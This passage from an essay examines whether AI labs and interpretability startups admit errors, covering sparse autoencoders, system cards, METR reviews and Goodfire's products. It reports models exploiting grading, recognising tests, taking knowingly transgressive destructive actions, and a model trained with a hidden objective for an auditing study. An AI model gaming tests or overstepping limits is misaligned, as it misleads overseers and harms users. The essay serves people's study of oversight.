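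The disagreement also doesn't follow company lines exactly. Marks attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems, the task SAEs are supposed to do best. The rest of his case depends on uses like the one with the biographies. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers in his field who are still more ambitious than he is have a reasonable view of the evidence, and his own team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent test.

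Incentives could still have influenced what people sincerely believed, and the public record cannot rule this out. But they probably had more effect on how the labs announced their conclusions. Nanda has said that he wrote the March 2025 post "slightly provocatively" to help move the field away from SAEs, and that many readers wrongly took it to mean that SAEs were useless. A researcher who wants to redirect a field has a reason to draw attention to a negative result, while one still using the method will tend to mention its flaws in the course of other work.

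### A concession or a change of priorities?

DeepMind did concede some things. It had predicted that SAE probes would generalise better than linear ones, and it reported that they did worse. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by trying to improve reconstruction scores without knowing what a better score was worth. It had learned little about whether SAEs could fulfil their promise in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. This is a rare concession of the fourth kind of error described earlier, a research programme that does not justify the resources spent on it.

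DeepMind did not withdraw a published result. The improvements in scores that it had reported for new kinds of SAE were real, and Gemma Scope contained what it was supposed to contain. The largest hope, that SAEs would reveal a complete set of a model's concepts, had never been a finding that DeepMind could retract. Many people in the field had shared that hope, and Anthropic had warned in its own papers that the method was incomplete.

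DeepMind's decision was mostly a change in priorities, and the team was unusually frank about its reasons. It said that it might return to SAEs if somebody fixed their main problems, and that it was very hard to tell which flaws were fundamental. When a lab drops a method without explanation, other researchers can't learn from its mistake. DeepMind published its data sources, its failed attempts to improve the SAEs and its doubts about its own test, which gave Marks enough detail to argue that DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson.

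## Does relying on interpretability in safety decisions make labs readier to admit error?

When Google DeepMind made SAEs a lower priority, the decision affected little beyond its research plans. An error has more serious consequences if a lab has used an interpretability finding to justify releasing a model, because people may already depend on that model when the error is discovered. A lab in that position might be slow to admit the error, or it might look for errors earlier and more thoroughly than it otherwise would.

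A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the evidence appears in a system card, a long document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess how likely its current models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

### From a measurement to a release

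Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is a fairly simple example of how interpretability can be used in such an argument. The model behaved well in some safety tests, but it seemed to recognise them, so this was weak evidence of what it would do for a real user. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted the direction in the model's activity associated with being tested, as described earlier, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

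That 8% is a measurement, which might support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in about 8% of such situations if it took them to be real. The company then has to decide whether that rate is low enough for a release, given its other safeguards and the fact that the situations were designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Each step needs an assumption. If the subtraction removed only part of the model's recognition, the true rate could be higher than 8%. If it damaged the model's judgement in general, the damage caused some of the misbehaviour and the true rate could be lower. Researchers can check for damage by subtracting an arbitrary direction of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much, which is the same idea as testing a method on a null model. The step from claim to decision also assumes that the test situations resemble the ones real users create, which studying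 the model's internals cannot establish.

The consequences of an error depend on which step it affects. A bug in the 8% figure would require rerunning the test, but if the direction turned out not to represent recognition of tests at all, Anthropic would have to doubt its conclusions about every model it had assessed this way.

### How much weight the system cards give it

By April 2026, analysis of a model's internals had its own section in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, within the alignment assessment and after long sections on behaviour such as honesty. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that work, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to find the features that influenced the model's output. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame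 over moral wrongdoing". Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it, and suppressed those signs to see whether the behaviour changed.

The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a clearer idea of how much Anthropic relies on interpretability. Its summary ranks Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview and roughly level with Opus 4.8, based on behavioural tests. Interpretability helped to explain one kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". This explanation was unwelcome, because a model that knowingly breaks a rule is more worrying than one that misunderstands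 it.

The same card apparently contains a result that Anthropic could hardly have got from the model's behaviour. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the card, about 24% of training episodes in certain coding environments where the model had a high chance of exploiting the grading showed signs that it thought it was being graded. It exploited the grading in 6% of episodes. The signs were visible almost only through interpretability tools. They were associated with changes in how the model presented its work, such as more hedging, but not with changes in the code.

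"Aware" is a strong word for what such tools measure, though Anthropic's verb, "indicate", leaves some room for doubt. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" might become active because the model is doing something wrong, or merely because the text in front of it is about wrongdoing. A sensible label does not show which, since Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAE features can score well on interpretability even when little of what the SAE found was learned. It would be useful to compare the feature's activity when the model breaks a rule with its activity when the model reads about somebody else breaking the same rule.

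In September 2026, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so models' behaviour prompted the change. The card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), released on 9 November, again covers the models' internals in one part of its alignment chapter. Other parts cover training, trial use by staff, automated audits of behaviour and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

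In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's risk ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement rather than applying a formula. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. But readers can't work out how much a rating would change if an interpretability result were wrong, which makes it easier for a lab to correct the result and keep the rating. At present the ratings seem to depend much more on behaviour and incidents than on interpretability.

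### Why reliance could slow correction

Suppose a lab did depend on interpretability, and released a model only if a scan of its internals found nothing wrong. To put invented numbers on this, let one model in ten have a serious hidden problem, and let the lab's rule be that the chance of such a problem must be below 5% at release. The lab believes that the scan catches 80% of problems and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance that the model has a problem is

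(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%,

and the lab releases it. A researcher then discovers that the scan catches only 30% of problems. Putting 0.7 in place of 0.2 gives 7.2%, which breaks the lab's own rule, and it does so for every model that the lab has released on the strength of a clean scan.

A researcher who reported an error in a measurement would also be telling managers that they may have to reconsider several products and delay the next one. Even without suppressing the finding, managers might delay a response by asking for more evidence. That would be reasonable, since refutations in this field are often only partly right, but the extra work could take months.

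Leaders may also have made public promises about the method. For example, Dario Amodei wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, with the goal that it "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped that researchers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses in its safeguards. He wrote that such scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested its most capable models before release. He also said Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, in industries where customers need explanations for decisions.

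A chief executive's deadline gives staff a reason to interpret mixed results generously, and it would make it embarrassing to admit plainly that the tools do not work. But Amodei left himself room to miss the 2027 date, which was a goal. He said he would "bet strongly" on a longer timeline, with interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought it too early for governments to mandate brain scans of AI models, because nobody could say what a law should require.

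The deadline is now close, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has met the goal or dropped it. The system cards suggest that interpretability finds some problems that behaviour alone would not reveal. It is harder to establish whether it finds most of them, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Anthropic could therefore miss the goal without having to admit it. If Amodei had promised that interpretability teams would find eight out of ten faults that colleagues had planted in a model, everyone could see by the end of 2027 whether they had.

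### Why reliance could speed it up

A lab that trusts a faulty interpretability scan may release a harmful model to its customers or use it on its own systems, so it has a strong reason to find out whether the scan works. A university group that publishes a mistaken account of a small network is unlikely to suffer comparable harm.

The earlier model of conceding shows when this reason is strong enough. With its original numbers, an author lost 3 by conceding and 10 if others exposed the error, so conceding was better when the chance of exposure was above 0.3. Suppose reliance adds 10 to the loss from exposure. If it also adds 3 to the loss from conceding, because releases are delayed and approvals reopened, the threshold is 6/20, which is still 0.3. If it adds only 1, the threshold falls to 0.2, and if it adds 6, the threshold rises to 0.45. With these numbers, reliance makes a lab readier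 to concede only when it adds more than about three times as much to the loss from exposure as to the loss from conceding.

Relying on interpretability could also make errors more likely to be exposed, because a model that misbehaves in public can reveal the error without help from outside researchers. However, a model may behave well for years even if the scan that cleared it was worthless.

Admitting that a tool is faulty before it has been used to approve a release causes some delay. If the lab has already used the tool to approve five releases, the admission puts all five approvals in doubt. So a lab has most reason to test a tool before first using it in a decision, and a growing reason not to test it again afterwards. The company also bears most of the loss if a fault is exposed, whereas the awkwardness of admitting it falls on particular people, who may have moved to another job by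 the time anything goes wrong.

Anthropic has conceded errors in its safety documents, though the known examples are not about interpretability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's 186-page document from that month, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected the company's rating for chemical and biological risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much bad news the company had volunteered, assuming it had not left out the worst. But no rating rose above "low", so these concessions did not make Anthropic withdraw anything.

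Small corrections are routine. Two days after its release in June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had a dated list of changes at the front. The changes included corrections to the description of one graph and to a test result that the company had attributed to the wrong setting. A list like this makes it easy to admit a mistake and lets readers of the new version see at once that something has changed. A correction to an interpretability result would fit naturally in such a list.

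### A test that the tools could fail

Staff who have a reason to test their tools need a test with a known answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a language model to pursue a goal that its answers would not readily reveal. They then asked teams who did not know the goal to investigate the model.

The goal concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. It also exploited some of the remaining flaws, which suggested that it had learned the general goal of pleasing reward models and not just a list of tricks.

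Four teams had up to three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, and it failed. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to get the model to reveal the goal.

This is better evidence than a convincing picture of a feature, because a team could have given the wrong answer. But all three successes involved the same model. Even if the teams had worked on three separate models, a set of methods that finds a planted goal only half the time would succeed in all three cases one time in eight. The result therefore can't support the 80% figure in the invented example above. The game also didn't include a model without a planted goal, so it couldn't test how often a team would report a goal that did not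 exist.

The game also doesn't isolate the value of interpretability. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its failure may have had little to do with interpretability. Amodei, who described the game in his essay, claimed only that some teams had used interpretability productively and that the methods still needed to scale.

A failure in such a game would have been easy to admit because no release depended on the result. If labs ran many of these games before each important decision, using some models with different hidden goals and some with none, and published the results, each tool would have a known success rate. A later correction would then change a number that everyone already knew was uncertain.

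### Promising less

In May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argued that interpretability is worth pursuing, but that neither it nor any other current approach is likely to show with high confidence that a very capable model is not deceiving people.

One of his reasons is that the tools are imperfect. An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of a network's activity, and nobody knows what is in the missing part. Another is that showing the absence of something is much harder than showing its presence. A researcher who finds no deceptive plan in a model's activity may have looked in the wrong place. Nanda acknowledged that judging a model by its behaviour also has serious weaknesses, so he recommended using several imperfect methods together, including interpretability.

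Combining methods also leaves a lab with less to take back when one method proves less reliable than it thought. Suppose the lab in the example adds a behavioural test that catches 80% of problems, independently of the scan. If both tests find nothing, the estimated chance of a hidden problem is about 0.4%. When the researcher discovers that the scan catches only 30%, the estimate rises to about 1.5%, still well below the limit of 5%. The lab can publish the correction without reopening any approvals. But the second test adds nothing if it misses the same problems as the scan.

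Nanda was criticising a hope he had once found more persuasive, and he wrote less than six weeks after his team had published its negative results on SAEs. His view made it easy for DeepMind to admit the limits of any particular tool. But the claim that "interpretability is a useful part of a larger set of safeguards" is so cautious that hardly any experiment could refute it, and a lab could go on believing it about a tool that contributes nothing. Modest claims best help labs correct errors when they include a figure for how much the tool should catch.

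### Who can check from outside

Outsiders, chiefly METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, have corrected Anthropic's safety claims. METR has examined the company's risk arguments since at least its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence for this, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, so here, too, the lab could fix the argument without changing the decision. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

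A more awkward case followed in the autumn. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Doubled progress due to AI is a threshold in the company's safety policy, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. But the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

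In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As Cotra notes, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That wording put the threshold in the future, so the filing did not concede that the August statement had been wrong. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

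METR could make this correction because it had seen the private report. Its access has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not remove anything. The same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

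Even when METR has better access, others still cannot check its result. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but readers could not judge whether METR had weighed the hidden evidence correctly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

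Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra said outsiders should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the risk for themselves and tell which evaluators are doing good work.

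This applies fairly strongly to the claim that Mythos 5 is aware of its transgressions. To test it, an outsider would need the model's internal activity, the SAE, the prompts and the rule for deciding when a feature counts as active. Anthropic keeps the model's weights private, so nobody can run such a test without the company's permission. Researchers can try the same method on an open model, such as those covered by Gemma Scope 2, but that would test the general method, not Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5. METR's staff had records and interviews for their November assessment, but they didn't ask to try the unreleased models and weren't given the chance. A commercial partner might get more access to a lab's models, as Goodfire may through its partnership with OpenAI, but it would have a business relationship to protect.

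Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding some facts than others. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help a competitor. Knowing how often the "guilt and shame" feature is active when the model does something harmless would probably not help a competitor much, but it would help outsiders a good deal in judging whether the feature's label is right.

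## How does selling interpretability tools affect a company's willingness to correct itself?

Whether a startup that sells interpretability tools has a reason to admit its mistakes depends a good deal on what its customers can find out for themselves. Those customers mostly want their own models to perform better, whereas METR writes for people who want to know whether an AI company's models are safe.

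### What a buyer can check

Economists call a service a credence good if buyers have to take its quality on trust even after using it. Car repair is one example, because a driver whose garage has replaced a part often can't tell, even months later, whether the old part was faulty. The problem is worst when the seller both diagnoses the fault and charges for fixing it.

An explanation of an AI model is often a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort complaints, and an interpretability company tells the bank that one feature in the model represents "financial hardship". The label fits the examples the bank's staff look at, but they have no list of right answers to check it against. The model also sorts complaints the same way whether the label is right or wrong, so the bank could use the tool for years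 without noticing a mistake.

A tool is easier to judge when the company selling it promises a better outcome. If the company offers to halve the rate at which a chatbot makes things up, the customer can check 1,000 answers for errors before the work and 1,000 after it. A fall from 100 false answers to 50 is far too large to be luck. If the number stays near 100, the customer will complain, and the company will have to admit the failure, at least to that customer.

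A customer can check that a model's false answers have halved without testing the company's explanation for the improvement. The company may say that it found the part of the model where the false answers begin and trained the model to suppress it, when the same amount of ordinary training might also have halved the errors. A careful customer would ask for that comparison, but one that already has the improvement it paid for has little reason to fund a second experiment.

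Some outcomes are also too rare to measure. Say a model breaks out of its test environment once in 10,000 runs, and a company claims to have removed the cause. If the fix does nothing, there is a 5% chance that the next 30,000 runs will include no break-outs. The failures that worry people most are often this rare, so a safety product can be a credence good even when the seller promises an outcome.

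### What Goodfire has sold

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, has sold tools of both kinds. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced its first funding round in August 2024, led by the investment firm Lightspeed. Deng, one of the first employees, described the product as the first to apply interpretability research to understanding and editing models in practice, and compared the editing to brain surgery. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind.

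In September 2024 Goodfire put a demonstration online that let visitors chat with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, while turning its SAE features up or down. The accompanying paper, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, openly disclosed problems with the method. Some features changed the model's behaviour reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Users who wanted to stop a behaviour often had to turn down several near-duplicate features. Anthropic's Claude wrote the feature labels, and it had difficulty labelling many of the most influential features. These often respond to punctuation or formatting marks, and Claude tended to describe the mark rather than the information that the model had stored there. This was an important problem to disclose because buyers would presumably care most about the influential features.

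In December 2024, Goodfire turned the demonstration into a product, Ember, which let customers inspect and steer two Llama models through their own programs. Goodfire claimed that Ember could detect jailbreaks and turn up the feature for refusing, making a model much more resistant to them with no effect on performance, speed or cost. A customer could have tested that claim fairly easily.

Another of Goodfire's claims for Ember is harder to judge. Goodfire had built a classifier for the mood of financial texts from three features, with labels such as "gradual improvement", that was right 75% of the time. The announcement gave no score for a simpler method. If 70% of the texts had been neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 70%. Goodfire also suggested, cautiously, that such classifiers might generalise better than models trained specially for the task. Three months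 later, Smith and colleagues reported that SAE probes generalised worse than linear probes. This did not quite refute Goodfire's suggestion, because Goodfire had made a different comparison.

The announcement left out the September warnings about weak features and poor labels. It mentioned only one difficulty, finding the right features at the right strength, and offered a new automatic mode to help with that. The earlier warnings were still online, but a manager deciding whether to buy Ember was more likely to read the announcement than the paper.

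In April 2025, a month after DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs, Goodfire made larger claims than before in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The company called Ember its flagship platform and said it gave "direct, programmable access" to a model's "internal thoughts". Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic joined it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in a statement that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for making models understandable.

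Goodfire's next round, in February 2026, raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The company's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, mentioned neither Ember nor SAEs. It described a "model design environment" for training, debugging and monitoring models, and reported results that mattered outside interpretability. Goodfire had halved the rate at which one language model made things up, and had found new signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a medical model. In April the company released Silico, a tool that lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training, according to MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026).

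Goodfire's sales material for Silico, *Understand and debug your AI model*, advertises about 30% more viable candidates from a model that designs materials. It also advertises a way of correcting a model for about a ninetieth of the cost of having a second language model judge its answers. Customers can check both figures against their own results and bills. They should still ask about the baseline, because a linear probe would also be far cheaper than running a second language model.

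Part of what Goodfire sells is still a credence good. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes a "health check" that finds problems inside a model before they affect its performance. A customer who fixes a problem before it does harm will never know whether it would have done any. Silico is also meant to fix the problems it finds, which puts Goodfire in the same position as the garage. A sceptical customer could test the health check by planting a fault in one copy of a model and seeing whether the check can tell it from an unaltered copy.

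Goodfire's Alzheimer's result combines a claim about the disease with a claim about a model. Prima Mente, a healthcare startup and one of Goodfire's first customers, had built a model that looks for Alzheimer's in fragments of DNA. SiliconANGLE reports that Goodfire's researchers found the model relying mainly on the length of the fragments, which had not appeared in the scientific literature as a sign of the disease. Medical researchers can test fragment length on new patients, and if it fails, everyone will know. But that would test only the claim about the disease. Goodfire could be right or wrong about what the model relies on, regardless of how well fragment length works in other patients.

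### Is a new product a correction?

In April 2025, Goodfire added a note above its Ember announcement, writing that Ember had grown into a general platform and that the post described "an early application". In February 2026, it added a note above its Llama 3 paper, writing that it had deprecated its SAE demonstration and the API through which customers' programs used the features. It gave no reason in the second note.

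Goodfire didn't write in either note that a claim had been wrong or too strong, so neither is a concession. A company can retire a product for many reasons. Running a model with 70 billion weights for outside users is expensive, and perhaps few customers wanted to steer Llama. Companies that train their own models may pay more. Or Goodfire may have found that steering with SAE features worked less well than it had hoped. Only in that case would the change of product amount to an unstated correction.

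Fairly good evidence suggests that Goodfire did not quietly give up on SAEs. McGrath defended them publicly after DeepMind's negative results. In October 2025 Goodfire published a piece on using SAE probes to detect personal information at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* still lists SAEs among Silico's tools, alongside probes and methods for tracing behaviour back to training data. SAEs went from being the product to one tool among several. Roughly the same thing happened at DeepMind, which, unlike Goodfire, explained its reasons at length.

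Those reasons matter to anyone who relied on the old product. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, was an early user of Ember. A researcher with results from Ember would want to know whether its features had proved unreliable or merely unprofitable, because only unreliability would be a reason to redo the work. Goodfire did at least release the SAEs behind Ember, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, so other people can test them without the company's help.

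News of a quiet withdrawal also spreads slowly. API Evangelist, a site that rates companies' programming interfaces, still listed the Ember API in its profile *Goodfire* in October 2026, eight months after the note.

Sales have little influence on the smallest errors. Goodfire's Llama 3 paper uses a score called fidelity to evaluate its SAE. The formula is the one for loss recovered, but Goodfire seems to have left out the "1 −" at the front. A perfect SAE therefore scores 0 and a useless one scores 1, which is backwards for a measure of fidelity. The error was still there after the company added its note in 2026. It probably misled nobody, and it is no worse than the 1/n that Anthropic corrected in its notes. But nobody at Goodfire had much reason to reread an old paper about a product the company no longer offered.

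### Who hears the bad news

Customers who test their results can force a company to correct itself, but often only in private. If Goodfire's Silico fails on a drug company's model, the drug company complains and Goodfire tries to fix the problem. The next customer may not hear about the failure, because the contract may require both sides to keep the work confidential and the drug company may not want its competitors to know that its model had problems.

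The earlier model of conceding can represent this if we apply it twice. In the example of a startup whose customers would be angry to learn of a hidden fault, the company did better to admit it when the chance of exposure was above 0.35. A customer with good measurements might have an 80% chance of discovering the fault, so the company should tell that customer. If the public has a 10% chance, the company does better to tell nobody else. It is then candid and silent about the same fault. (In practice admitting a fault to one customer would also cost less than admitting it to everyone, which strengthens the point.)

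Having few customers probably widens this gap. Goodfire said in February 2026 that it worked "deeply and selectively" and was looking for a few more partners. A company with ten customers will listen carefully to each, since losing one could cost it a tenth of its income. For the same reason, it will be slow to publish anything that embarrasses a customer.

Investors add to the pressure for silence because so much money is involved. Goodfire raised $207 million in its three rounds. If news of a flaw reduced the value of a company worth $1.25 billion by 2%, its shareholders would lose $25 million on paper, which may be more than a startup earns from any one customer. A company about to raise money therefore has a reason to delay an awkward announcement until the round has closed. A long delay is risky, since investors can sue if they discover that the founders hid a serious fault. But a research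 method that works less well than hoped is seldom a clear enough fault to sue over, especially when specialists still disagree about it.

Rivals have a reason to expose each other's errors, but a startup that persuades buyers that one company's explanations are unreliable may also make them doubt the startup's own. Questioning the field's evidence in general is safer. Martian, whose staff co-wrote the paper on checks that never get published, and Guide Labs, which employs Adebayo, could both benefit if buyers demanded better evidence. Free tools may put more pressure on sellers than rivals do, because a customer who can download DeepMind's SAEs, or train a linear probe in an afternoon, can compare the results with those of an expensive product.

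The best reason to expect public corrections from Goodfire is that its researchers want other researchers to respect them. In 2025 Goodfire boasted that its team had written three of the most-cited papers in mechanistic interpretability. Such researchers can move to a lab or a university, where hiding a known flaw would count against them. In June 2025 the company published a replication of circuit tracing, Anthropic's method for following a model's computations. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, and Goodfire tested the method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood, so the results could be checked against a known answer. Goodfire also helped to organise the meeting for which Potts wrote that interpretability had no success story yet. Neither action put Goodfire's own products at risk, so both are only weak evidence of what it would do if a paying customer's results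 depended on a mistake.

Outsiders can check some of Goodfire's applied work. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models together with their training data, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same materials and try to repeat the work. Goodfire's claims about this work therefore face much the same scrutiny as a university's, and a mistake in them is much more likely to become public than one in work for a bank or a drug company.

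This suggests that selling tools makes a company quicker to fix errors that its customers can measure, but slower to publish them. When the product is a credence good, meaning customers can't judge its quality even after using it, selling it does little to speed up fixes.

### Working inside OpenAI

OpenAI, one of the best-informed potential customers, took an interest in Goodfire in 2026. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information added in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher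 who has argued that neural networks may be easier to understand than most people think.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. A price of $5 billion would have been four times Goodfire's February valuation. "More valuable" might mean more useful, since an independent company can work for every lab, or worth more money later.

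On 16 November the two companies became partners instead. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Goodfire and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI said the findings were mainly for its own researchers, but that Goodfire would also publish some as the work progressed. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting help with interpretability.

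Selling to OpenAI is a good way for Goodfire to find its mistakes, because OpenAI's researchers have the weights, the training data and an interpretability team of their own. If Goodfire tells them that certain training examples made a model deceptive, they can remove the examples, retrain the model and see whether the deception goes away. Hardly any other customer could afford to run that test.

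What the public will learn is less certain. The terms for the other assessors are firmer on this. Apollo Research, for example, will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

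The non-profit Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce controls its own report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused.

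OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role doesn't detail what Goodfire will publish or when. The programme has general rules on conflicts of interest and publication, which may also bind Goodfire. Even so, Goodfire could easily fulfil a promise to publish "learnings and findings" without publishing any failures. Suppose it tries ten ways of spotting a problem during training and three of them work. If it publishes only those three, everything it publishes may be true, but readers will still greatly overestimate the tools.

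Outside critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. For Goodfire, being seen as an independent assessor may matter more than access, because people may then give its published successes more weight than they would give a supplier's account of work for a client.

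Anthropic's investment in Goodfire complicates the partnership further. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. In this case, the assessed company's closest rival has invested in the evaluator. That could give Goodfire a reason to be hard on OpenAI, or to take special care to avoid seeming so, and it certainly gives OpenAI a reason to limit what Goodfire sees and takes away. Goodfire may need both companies, since few others train models this large, so publishing a result that annoyed either would be risky.

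Confidentiality is a poor excuse for hiding faults in Goodfire's own methods. If a feature seems to detect deception in an unreleased OpenAI model but turns out to respond to any story about a liar, Goodfire can warn its other customers about the method used to find that feature without revealing anything about the model. It could also publish a list of its planned analyses before running them, then report how each one turned out, with confidential details removed. Readers would then learn about the failed analyses as well as the successful ones.

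## Why did an author of the first evidence for superposition reject it only six years later?

The best-known correction from Goodfire concerns research the company had no part in. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works there, wrote that he and Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, had misread the circuit they used to introduce superposition when both were at OpenAI. (A circuit is a group of connected neurons that do a job together.) By then superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, had become a main reason for building SAEs. In the same essay Cammarata made the much larger claim that people can understand most neurons directly, which is convenient for a company that sells interpretability.

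### A car among the dogs

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They called their main claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. They thought stating a strong version of an idea was useful even if it might turn out to be false.

Some of the findings in "Zoom In" had a lot of support. "Zoom In" gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. For example, the researchers drew curves at different angles and checked that the right neurons fired. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand and found that it behaved much like the real ones.

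Olah and colleagues had far less evidence for superposition. In one circuit, the network detected cars from parts such as wheels and windows, then seemed to spread the car signal across a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They suggested that the network did this to fit more features into a limited number of neurons. Suppose a car activates dog neurons 1 and 3 together, while any one breed of dog activates only one of them. A later neuron could then detect cars by firing only when both are active.

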